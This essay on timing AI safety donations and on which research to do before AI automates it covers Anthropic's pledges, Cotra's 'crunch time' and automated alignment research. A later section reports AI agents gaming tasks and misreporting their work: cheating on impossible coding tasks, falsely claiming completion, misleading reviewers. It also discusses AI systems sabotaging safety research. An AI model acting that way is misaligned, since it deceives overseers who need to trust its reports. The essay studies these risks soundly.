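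Safety research done early in this period protects people for longer. If a company could halve the danger from the first day, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 50. If it halved the danger only after half the total danger had passed, the risk would fall to 65 percent. Gan therefore finds that a company taking computing power from customers for safety research should take a larger share early on. Doing so lowers the risk from 75 percent to 51, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14.

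Early research has a drawback if later research is more productive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan studies this problem for a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1 percent and delay development by no more than a year. Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months even if the company developing the system used all its computing power. The company has 30 months at most, so it can't meet both limits if research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

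One of Gan's plans is to do only safety research at first and then follow the original path of development. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. If research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the risk is 8 percent.

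These results come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. Gan's analysis also starts when AI automates software engineering. The papers can therefore help a company decide what to do after that point, but a donor can't use them to decide how fast to spend before then.

Dickens returned to the donor's problem with a much simpler rule in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (posted May 2026). He assumes that his money will stop mattering after a "singularity", and he wants to give the same amount every year until then. He chose equal amounts because early gifts can have compounding effects, later ones benefit from better information, and he doesn't know which matters more.

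If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20 percent of his starting wealth each year. If it were ten years away, he would give 10 percent. If the two dates were equally likely, he would assign half his money to each plan, giving 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent a year for five more. With a full probability distribution whose median is seven years, he should give about 20 percent in the first year and less each year after that. He recommends recalculating before each gift, since every year without a singularity changes the forecast.

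A donor can roughly apply the same rule to Ord's forecast. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI arrives in two years, 10 percent in four, 30 percent in eight, 40 percent in 35, and 10 percent so late that it hardly affects this year's gift. Dividing each probability by its number of years and adding the results gives about 12 percent of the fund for the first year. Five of those 12 percentage points come from the chance that AI arrives in two years, so the donor needs to think hardest about the next few years.

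The rule leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects returns of about 5 percent a year after inflation, which would change the answer little. One commenter thought funds that bet on AI could earn 50 to 100 percent a year, and argued that the industries behind AI might grow thirtyfold over about a decade. Thirtyfold growth in ten years is about 40 percent a year, which is below that range. Dickens replied that high returns over the past few years are no reason to expect more, since other investors have seen them too. Dickens added that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

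The rule also omits that other people will probably donate more as they become richer and more worried about AI, and another commenter's giving depends largely on this.

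## Giving before a large wave of new donations

Dickens's rule leaves out other donors, a serious omission for anyone deciding in December 2026. The founders and staff of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have pledged well over $100 billion in shares to charity and should be able to sell or give away most of those shares during 2027. A donor with savings can give to AI safety groups before that money reaches them, or stay invested and give later, when far more people are giving.

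### The pledges and the dates

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing repeats the seven co-founders' pledge to give 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropic causes, but describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the pledge at $112 billion. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

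The table values the main sources of money at $83 a share. The figures for staff and the company's match are rescaled from TechCrunch estimates that Canelakes reports.

| Source | Value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | $46 billion | With the staff pledges |
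| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |

Most of these dates follow from the lock-up, the period after a share sale when insiders may not sell. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though substantial portions of both groups' shares can be released earlier, after quarterly results. Staff could sell some shares immediately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) gives the limit as 10 percent of the group's locked-up securities, which MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts at up to 315 million shares. Various holders can sell more shares on dates between 15 December and 2 February.

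The founders can give away shares without giving up control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98 percent of a stake and still help decide how to vote that share.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving could be as large as all of this. The foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reported in March (NPR 2026). Its work includes preparing society for AI and curing diseases, so only some of its money will go to reducing existential risk.

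### What AI safety receives now

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that by late summer it had spent more than twice as much as in 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

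Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies AI safety philanthropy, estimates that AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. He thinks the total has recently been growing by 60 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer counted $80 million from Coefficient Giving in 2021, and going from $80 million to $1.2 billion in five years is growth of 72 percent a year. The two counts may define AI safety differently, but they suggest 60 percent a year is a reasonable guess for recent growth.

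Stein-Perlman also expects more than $100 billion in today's money to eventually be available for AI safety, most of it from Anthropic shares. The next table starts from the $1.5 trillion valuation and applies his guesses about who owns the company and how much of each group's stake will support AI safety well.

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part of the stake that supports AI safety well | Amount |
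|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | $26 billion |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | $50 billion |
| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | $35 billion |

These add up to about 7.4 percent of the company, which Stein-Perlman rounds down to 7 percent, or $105 billion. He calls the inputs quick guesses. The founders' row seems cautious, since he assumes that only about a fifth of the money they have pledged will be well spent on AI safety. The staff row looks high, since he assumes that staff have pledged 65 percent of their shares and TechCrunch's estimate is far lower. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the reported value of the equity held by Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, about ten times TechCrunch's estimate of their pledges.

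Even with the company's match, staff pledges come to only $66 billion at the offering price, so three-quarters would have to go to good AI safety work to reach $50 billion. If a quarter did, the total for all three groups would be about $77 billion, still 48 times what the field receives in 2026.

### Kaufman's reasons for giving early

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio, was considering donating from his savings as well as giving his usual half of his income. He reasoned, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that a donor who expects her favourite charities to receive a lot of money next year should see her own dollars as worth more now.

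Kaufman imagined a charity that will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 who can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. Her choice determines when the charity gets the second $100,000. That money would raise this year's budget by 9 percent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or next year's by 1 percent, from $10 million to $10.1 million. If returns are logarithmic in each year, it does 8.7 times as much good this year as next year.

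This assumes that returns diminish with the amount donated each year. If they diminished with the total donated across all years instead, she would have no reason to hurry. Kaufman explained in a reply that he made this assumption because charities usually make better use of smooth funding than of a sudden jump.

He also expected money to stop being the main limit on some charities, because programmes take time to expand. In his experience, a group can't spend ten times as much as soon as somebody offers the money. Suppose a charity can triple its budget in a year without waste. If it has $1 million this year, it can use only $3 million of the $10 million offered next year. Each extra $100,000 now lets it use another $300,000 of other people's money next year. This second effect disappears if next year's donors offer less than $3 million, since the charity could then use all of it anyway.

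Other funders may also be expecting the new donations. One person who replied to Kaufman pointed out that a large funder should move money from years when it does less good to years when it does more, until the difference is gone. If such a funder moved $4 million forward in Kaufman's example, the charity would have $5 million this year and $6 million next year, and a dollar now would do only 1.2 times as much good as a dollar later. Coefficient Giving may be spending faster in 2026 partly for this reason, though nobody outside it can tell how much of the change this explains.

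### Whether the money will come

Kaufman wrote when people were talking about a $300 billion valuation and a prediction market's median date for the share sale was June 2027. The sale came seven months before then, at five times that valuation. But AI safety giving didn't rise tenfold in 2026, and most of the new shares are still locked up, so a donor in December 2026 can still give before the large wave of new donations.

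Past technology fortunes give some reason to doubt that the new donations will be large or come soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger around AI could make Anthropic's donors act sooner. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and deciding takes time. He still expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually.

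Employees can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and has no deadline for passing the money on to charities. A gift in 2027 might therefore not fund any work until the 2030s. The value of all these pledges also depends on one company's share price, which fell almost 10 percent between its first close and 23 November.

For a small donor, these doubts matter less than they seem to. Suppose the charity in Kaufman's example will receive $10 million next year if the new donors appear and $1 million if they don't. Assume logarithmic returns, on a scale where doubling one year's budget is worth 0.69. Giving all $200,000 now is then worth 0.077 more than splitting it between the two years if the new donors appear, and only 0.008 less if they don't. Ignoring interest, she should give it all now if the chance of the tenfold rise is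 above 10 percent.

A charity has more to lose than a donor if the expected donations don't arrive. The donor has only given a year earlier than was ideal, but a charity that hired in anticipation of the money may have to lay people off. After FTX collapsed, people who had left jobs to start safety projects had to compete for much less money than they had expected.

### How fast savings have to grow

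Suppose a donor's investments grow by a factor R in a year and other people's yearly giving grows by a factor g. If the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/(yearly giving)^k, waiting a year multiplies the good her money does by R/g^k, so waiting is better only if R is greater than g^k.

| How returns diminish each year | Return needed if others' giving grows 60% | Return needed if others' giving doubles |
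|---|---|---|
| Square root (k = 0.5) | 26% | 41% |
| Logarithmic (k = 1) | 60% | 100% |
| Steeper (k = 1.5) | 102% | 183% |

Stein-Perlman guesses that doubling yearly spending on AI safety would roughly halve the effect of the next dollar, as logarithmic returns predict. On his figures, savings therefore have to grow by more than 60 percent a year to do more good than giving now. At an ordinary return of 5 percent, a dollar saved for one year does 66 percent as much good as a dollar given now, and one saved for three years does 28 percent as much.

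Ord puts the chance that AI arrives first at one in five over five years, or about 4.4 percent a year. This raises the required return from 60 to 67 percent. If donors also learned enough each year to make every dollar 10 percent more effective, the required return would fall to 52 percent. Both adjustments matter less than what other donors do.

The new philanthropists' giving may also grow in one large step rather than by 60 percent every year. The blogger Nan Ransohoff, who works at Stripe, assumed that they would spend 10 percent of their assets a year. A tenth of Stein-Perlman's $105 billion would be $10.5 billion, or 6.6 times what AI safety groups receive in 2026. If yearly giving reached that level in 2029 and returns to giving were logarithmic, a donor who saved until then would need to earn 87 percent a year to do as much good as by giving now.

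Owning Anthropic shares would not help much. If the share price doubles and other donors' giving doubles with it, each dollar does half as much good, so a share does no more good than before. Stein-Perlman advises donors who hold the shares to sell most of them as soon as they can, partly because AI safety philanthropists already own too much of one company and partly because money will be scarcer, and so more useful, if Anthropic fails.

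### The seven-billion-dollar estimate

According to Stein-Perlman, paying for every AI safety nonprofit until superintelligence arrives would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. The calculation starts from spending of $1.5 billion a year that grows by a factor of 1.6, and assumes that invested money doubles each year. Spending at a date t years from now runs at 1.5 × 1.6^t billion dollars a year, but a funder has to set aside only 1/2^t of that today. The amount to set aside is therefore 1.5 × 0.8^t. Adding this up over all future dates gives

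1.5 / ln(2/1.6) = 6.7 billion dollars.

Stein-Perlman lowers this estimate a little because superintelligence will arrive in finite time, and raises it a little because spending may grow faster than he assumed. He also calls the estimate unstable because the growth factor of 1.6 is close to 2. If spending grew by a factor of 1.9 instead, the estimate would be $29 billion.

The table keeps spending growth at 60 percent and changes the return and the date. The second date matches Ord's median.

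| Yearly investment return | Cost until 2031 | Cost until 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 60% | $7.5 billion | $18 billion |
| 20% | $17 billion | $159 billion |
| 5% | $26 billion | $555 billion |

A return of 100 percent a year is a very strong assumption. Stein-Perlman bases his optimism partly on two AI-focused hedge funds that he says have recently grown about fivefold a year. A commenter replied that one of them had grown far more slowly, and that both would struggle to earn such returns with much more money to invest.

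The largest figures in the last column aren't realistic either, because 60 percent growth can't last twelve years. By 2038 nonprofits would be spending $422 billion a year, about two-thirds of what all Americans gave to charity in 2025. If spending instead grew by 60 percent a year until 2031, when it reached $16 billion, and then stayed there until 2038, it would cost $99 billion today, assuming a 5 percent return. That is almost exactly the amount Stein-Perlman expects the community to have.

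The claim that AI safety has far more money than its nonprofits can use is well supported if superintelligence arrives by about 2031. Even at a 5 percent return, the nonprofits would use only about a quarter of $100 billion by then. If superintelligence arrives in 2038 and the money earns ordinary returns, it could run out before then.

He thinks the community should spend faster, although his own numbers seem to support waiting, since money that doubles each year outpaces giving that grows by 60 percent. He expects the community to have so much money that the last dollars will go to something less useful than today's nonprofits, chiefly hiring AI systems to do safety research. He estimates that an extra $1 billion for nonprofits now is equivalent to lowering the risk of AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points, and that the same sum saved for AI labour is equivalent to about 0.04 points, or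 perhaps 0.1 with better investments. These estimates already allow for investment growth, and he calls the ones for AI labour very unstable.

### Whether the field can spend faster

If returns are logarithmic, doubling the $1.6 billion that AI safety groups receive this year would reduce takeover risk by about 0.17 percentage points, on Stein-Perlman's estimate. Adding another $1.6 billion would reduce it by a further 0.10 points or so. These reductions are possible only if someone can find projects to fund.

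Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving guesses that between 30 and 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In 2025 the organisation's technical safety team had three grant investigators and gave away more than $140 million, or about $47 million per investigator. At that rate, 30 to 60 people could handle $1.4 to $2.8 billion a year. The field's present spending falls within this range, so most evaluators are probably busy already. Giving $10.5 billion a year at the same rate would take more than 220 evaluators.

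Funders can give away more money with the same staff by making larger grants. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Judging one grant of that size takes much less work than judging thirty-six small ones. But this shifts work to Redwood, which has to find and train people to use the money.

Hazell's experience suggests that, until recently, a shortage of good projects was not the main limit on giving. His team's giving rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as its headcount tripled, and he says the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If returns had been logarithmic, the additional grants would have done only half as much good per dollar as the last grants made at the lower level. The most likely explanation is that good applicants had been waiting for someone to read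 their applications. However, this is one funder's judgement of its own grants, made before their results could be known, and it covers a much smaller increase than a rise to $10 billion.

More money won't produce senior grantmakers quickly. Coefficient Giving said it had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024 partly because it had trouble hiring qualified senior people. A donor who pays to train evaluators before the wave may do more good than one who funds another research project, since each evaluator could later direct tens of millions of dollars a year. The benefit depends on new donors relying on those evaluators instead of choosing grants themselves.

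Prizes would let funders spend more without judging every applicant in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft in 1996, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Success was easy to check because the winner had to fly to space twice within two weeks. AI safety has few goals that are as easy to check, and a badly chosen goal would pay people for meeting the test without making AI safer.

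Grants that are easy to get also attract people who care mainly about the money. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post about the expected Anthropic donations, recalls complaints from early 2022 that applicants were pretending to share effective altruists' goals to get grants. One commenter proposed requiring applicants to first show some useful work on the problem that nobody else had done. That would screen out many opportunists but also exclude able people who can't afford to work unpaid.

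### Donors with a stake in AI companies

If new donors dislike some kinds of work, groups doing that work will receive little of the new money. Transformer expects organisations that test AI models, do alignment research or write practical rules for companies to benefit most, and groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, to receive little. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial interest in it continuing to build AI. Many also sincerely believe that careful companies should stay at the frontier, so selling their shares might not change which groups they fund.

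The 60 percent rule doesn't hold for every charity. If other people's gifts to a campaign for a pause grow by only 10 percent a year, a supporter needs a return of just 10 percent to make waiting worthwhile, apart from the risk that AI arrives first. She may still want to give now because the campaign is urgent, but not because of competition from Anthropic's donors. Political groups are a mixed case because much of the pledged stock can go only to charities, which are allowed to do little lobbying, but Anthropic itself has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

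Groups that check AI companies' safety claims could face a conflict of interest if those companies' employees fund them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company. METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. Other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

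A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that organisations should disclose how much they receive from people with a large stake in AI and limit it to a fixed share of their budgets, and that the most sensitive organisations should refuse large gifts from these people. If a group set the limit at 20 percent, each dollar from an independent donor would allow it to accept 25 cents from those with a stake in AI. The commenter also worried that groups would censor themselves in the hope of future gifts, and a limit on actual donations cannot prevent that.

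Independent money could therefore become more valuable to these groups after the wave, especially if AI companies need more outside testing as their models improve. But Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have given away their Anthropic stake. If employees take over funding ordinary safety research, Coefficient Giving can move more of its money to groups that won't accept employees' donations. An independent donor who waited would then again be competing with a much larger funder.

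## Research that later AI systems could do

Donors may soon have more money for AI safety than human researchers can use, and AI systems may soon do research quickly and cheaply. A researcher choosing a problem today therefore has to ask whether AI will solve it in a few years anyway.

Suppose people will do 100 researcher-years of work on a problem before the deadline, and AI systems will do the equivalent of another 1,000. If returns are logarithmic in the total amount of research, the value of one more year of human research is proportional to 1/1,100. Without the AI systems it would be proportional to 1/100, so the AI work cuts the value of an extra human year to one eleventh.

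This result assumes that AI work can replace human work on every part of the problem, that people can trust that work, and that AI systems will do it before the deadline.

Drug discovery may come close to meeting all three. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that if AI soon speeds up the field dramatically, someone who searches for drug candidates by hand today will make a meaningful difference only until then. But they reject the broader view that people can leave every problem except alignment to superintelligent AI.

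If there is a probability p that all three assumptions hold, and people otherwise get no useful work from AI, then the expected value of a human research-year is p/11 + (1 − p) times its value without AI.

| Chance of useful AI work | AI does 10 times the human work | AI does 100 times the human work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

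Even a 20 percent chance that AI fails to help triples the value of human research, from 0.09 to 0.27, and nearly three-quarters of that value comes from the case in which AI fails. Once failure is a real possibility, its probability matters much more than whether AI would have done ten or a hundred times the human work. However, human research is a useful backup only if people have some chance of solving the problem alone. For example, 100 researcher-years of human work won't solve a problem that needs at least 500.

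### How long the useful period lasts

AI systems may become good at research only shortly before they become dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI research effort matches human effort, it will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5 percent.

Suppose safety research follows the same path, and all the human work on it amounts to five years at the current pace. If the deadline came after six months, AI would have added 1.2 years' worth of research, and a human research-year would keep 80 percent of its value. The figures would be 7.5 years and 40 percent after twelve months, and 194 years and 2.5 percent after twenty-four. AI would reach ten times the human total, as in the first example, after about 19 months.

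Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, calls this period "crunch time". In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she said that by default there might be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and AI that could easily take over the world. During that time, she would move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from the next systems. The AI systems would work on alignment, find and patch software vulnerabilities, develop defences against engineered diseases and help rivals negotiate.

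The plan requires a period of at least six months that people can recognise as it approaches, and AI systems that are good at more than improving AI. Cotra worries that systems might be very good at making their successors learn faster but useless for anything else. People would then know that crunch time had begun but lack AI systems that could help reduce the risk.

She thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies don't redirect enough labour. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because it would be under pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. Wiblin pointed out when introducing the interview that the companies describe this plan as their own, but none has committed to redirecting a particular share of its labour.

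The next table shows how much that share matters if the 100,000 AI workers are available for one year and people have done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work.

| Share of AI labour used for safety | AI researcher-years | Value of a human research-year, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.02 |

With Cotra's 100 workers, human research keeps almost all its value. Persuading the company to raise the share from 0.1 to 1 percent would add 900 researcher-years, nearly as much research as people have done in total. That persuasion has to start early because, Cotra says, big companies find sudden changes hard. She would like them to raise the share gradually as AI improves. A law that reserved half of all computing power for safety would need a definition of safety research, and regulators with enough technical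 knowledge to enforce it.

Cotra expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, but crunch time may come sooner than that forecast suggests. According to the introduction to StationLM's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI again, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true.

### What AI systems can already research

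In April 2026 Anthropic tested AI systems on a small version of a central safety problem, in which a weak supervisor has to train a stronger AI. A method's score is how much it closes the gap between the supervisor's performance and the best the stronger AI could achieve. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000.

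Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research was already practical. But the test used a small model as the student, and The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results vanished in production.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Teams of five Claude agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results for up to 48 hours. They couldn't see the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

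On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved behaviour on a test the agents did not know about. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, and allowed up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from failed attempts and their score was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the people never saw how their ideas performed. But the agents were far cheaper. At about $4 an hour each, five agents could run for the full 48 hours for $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 that eight hours of one researcher's time cost.

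Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results. A researcher who plans to spend next year improving scores on known problems may therefore add little. Someone still has to decide what to measure, and a poor choice can waste the agents' work. When the agents optimised for a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine what they find.

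The same study tested something closer to Cotra's plan, using one AI to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 had been told to fix, and the study didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

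Anthropic ran both of these tests, which measure what AI can do on selected tasks, not how much faster a whole safety team now works. Cotra said in October 2025 that her friends in safety research were getting big speed-ups, because much of their work resembles ordinary machine learning. She said AI helped her much less with decisions about grants. An earlier randomised trial by METR found that AI tools slowed software developers down, though Cotra didn't expect that to last.

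### Using AI that nobody has aligned yet

Leaving alignment research to AI may assume that somebody has already solved alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* includes this objection, quoting Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that the plan gets the order wrong because people have to align AI systems before they can rely on them for this work. If the first AI systems to do this research want power, they have a reason to sabotage it or hold back their best ideas. Cotra adds that they would have the same reason to sabotage work on biological defences or on helping people think more clearly.

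Carlsmith's main reply, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that the first AI systems to do alignment research don't have to be superintelligent. They could be only as good at it as the best human experts. Making such a system safe should be easier than making a superintelligence safe, and the system could then help with the harder task. If people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also align this weaker system. The reverse may not be true, so building the weaker system first could work even if people would fail to align a superintelligence directly.

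This reply depends on a stage when AI can help greatly but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot" and acknowledges that it may be very short or not exist. Safety could also require the most resources soon after this stage. AI about as able as people has few ways to seize power, and far more capable AI may benefit from methods that earlier systems have tested. In between, AI may automate work on capabilities faster than work on safety, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure.

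Even an honest AI system doing research can make mistakes that people don't notice. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can check by experiment, but less so about conceptual research, such as working out which dangers to expect or whether a safety argument holds. People have a poor record of settling such questions by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for checking other research. AI companies also need ways to check AI work in other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to develop some of these methods.

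Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this will be enough. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they ask what could go wrong even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming to sabotage it. Somebody has to combine all the research into an estimate of whether the next AI is safe. No experiment can test that estimate directly, because deploying a dangerous AI to see what it does could be catastrophic. If developers train these AIs to produce work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

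Errors can also arise when every individual paper is sound. Suppose people start with a 50 percent chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. The chance of scheming falls to 0.1 percent if the papers are independent, but only to 33 percent if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to produce papers that share a doubtful assumption, because they have the same training and blind spots.

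AI systems already sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 records of the agents' work. Mostly, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers warn that agents more determined to get a high score could be harder to catch.

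In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, discussed the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence in an interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours. Irving thought that the plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

The plan could still succeed despite this objection, but work on ways to check AI research can't wait until it does, because people need those checks before they rely on the research. Bowkis and colleagues propose a project in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error reviewers miss and which review methods catch errors.

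The simple model gives a rough idea of what such work is worth. In Cotton-Barratt's box, which runs from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, 100 years of human work give a 25 percent chance of success, and another 1,000 years of AI work raise it to 51 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance that people can use the AI work, one more year of ordinary research adds 0.03 percentage points to the overall chance of success. A year spent on methods for checking AI work does as much good if it raises the 80 percent by 0.11 points. To match ordinary research at that rate, 100 researcher-years would have to raise it to about 91 percent. That is a lot to expect of a whole field, but the first few people to work on a neglected method may well achieve more than 0.11 points a year each.

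### Work that more AI labour cannot hurry

AI may also do ten times as much work as all human researchers combined on one part of a problem and none on another. Suppose returns are logarithmic in each part, there are 100 human researchers, and AI will do the work of 1,000 researchers on the first part and none on the second. All 100 people should then work on the second part, as long as it is at least a tenth as important as the first.

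Research with serial depth may belong to the second part. Cotra's example is a deep theoretical problem, where a hundred AI systems can search for the next insight in parallel but can't skip ahead to the one after it. Suppose a theory of how AI systems behave on tasks nobody can check needs six insights, and AI takes three months to find each one. In a crunch time of one year, AI could find four, so it could finish the theory in time only if people had found the first two beforehand.

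Other work, such as stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic, takes calendar time because it involves factories, officials or the public. AI might design a better mask in a day, but somebody still has to build the factories, make the masks and store them. If a project takes one year of research and four years of construction, making the research a hundred times faster shortens it from five years to just over four. Cotra therefore thinks people should start on such infrastructure now.

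She says the same about ideas that need public support. The United States and China would find it hard to agree in a few months on a treaty to slow AI down and use it for safety if nobody had discussed one before. AI could help with the terms, but officials would still have to meet, persuade their governments and ratify the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that political leaders need time to learn about AI, because they may still be making the most important decisions when AI is changing fastest.

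Some preparation lets people use AI labour sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data for training AI on important problems, and changing the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models for sensitive work. If AI will do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work at a steady rate over a year, starting one month earlier adds about 83 researcher-years. The benefit is smaller if the same preparation also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

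### Decisions people make before the help arrives

Superintelligent AI can give excellent advice too late to change a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement had stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries are also setting rules for autonomous weapons now, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. If legal scholars wait for AI to draft better rules, governments may already have adopted worse ones by the time it can help.

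A small group could also use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, it would probably control later, more capable AI systems too, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. Safeguards against such a takeover have to be in place before those systems exist.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose that each has an even chance of winning, that the winner would hold all the power but give the loser 20 percent of it under the agreement, and that each country's value is the square root of its share of power. The agreement raises each country's expected value from 0.5 to 0.67, so both should sign. Once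 one country has won, keeping the promise lowers that country's value from 1 to 0.89, so it would have no reason to make the same offer then. People would also need to work out in advance how to bind the winner to the agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that changes people's preferences can wait, because both will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion. They still want at least a few people to become experts in these technologies now, in case the technologies affect other problems.

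The best time to pause AI development is harder to settle. If governments and companies will accept only a short pause, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it until AI systems could use the extra time to do safety research. An earlier pause would give that time mostly to human researchers. But Carlsmith notes that early restraint could make later restraint easier, since governments would have practised working together and built some of the necessary systems. People also have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead and promises to stop just before its AI becomes too dangerous. Cotra would like to stretch a one-year crunch time to ten or twenty years by advancing slowly throughout, because a long pause followed by a sudden restart could produce a dangerous jump in capabilities.

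## Saving money until AI systems can be hired

A donor who expects AI systems to do research cheaply within a few years could save her money until she can hire them, investing it in AI companies while she waits. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve, discussed this plan in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (30 July 2026). The research was at an early stage, and the argument has so far appeared in conversations and in a draft that Forethought showed to a few people.

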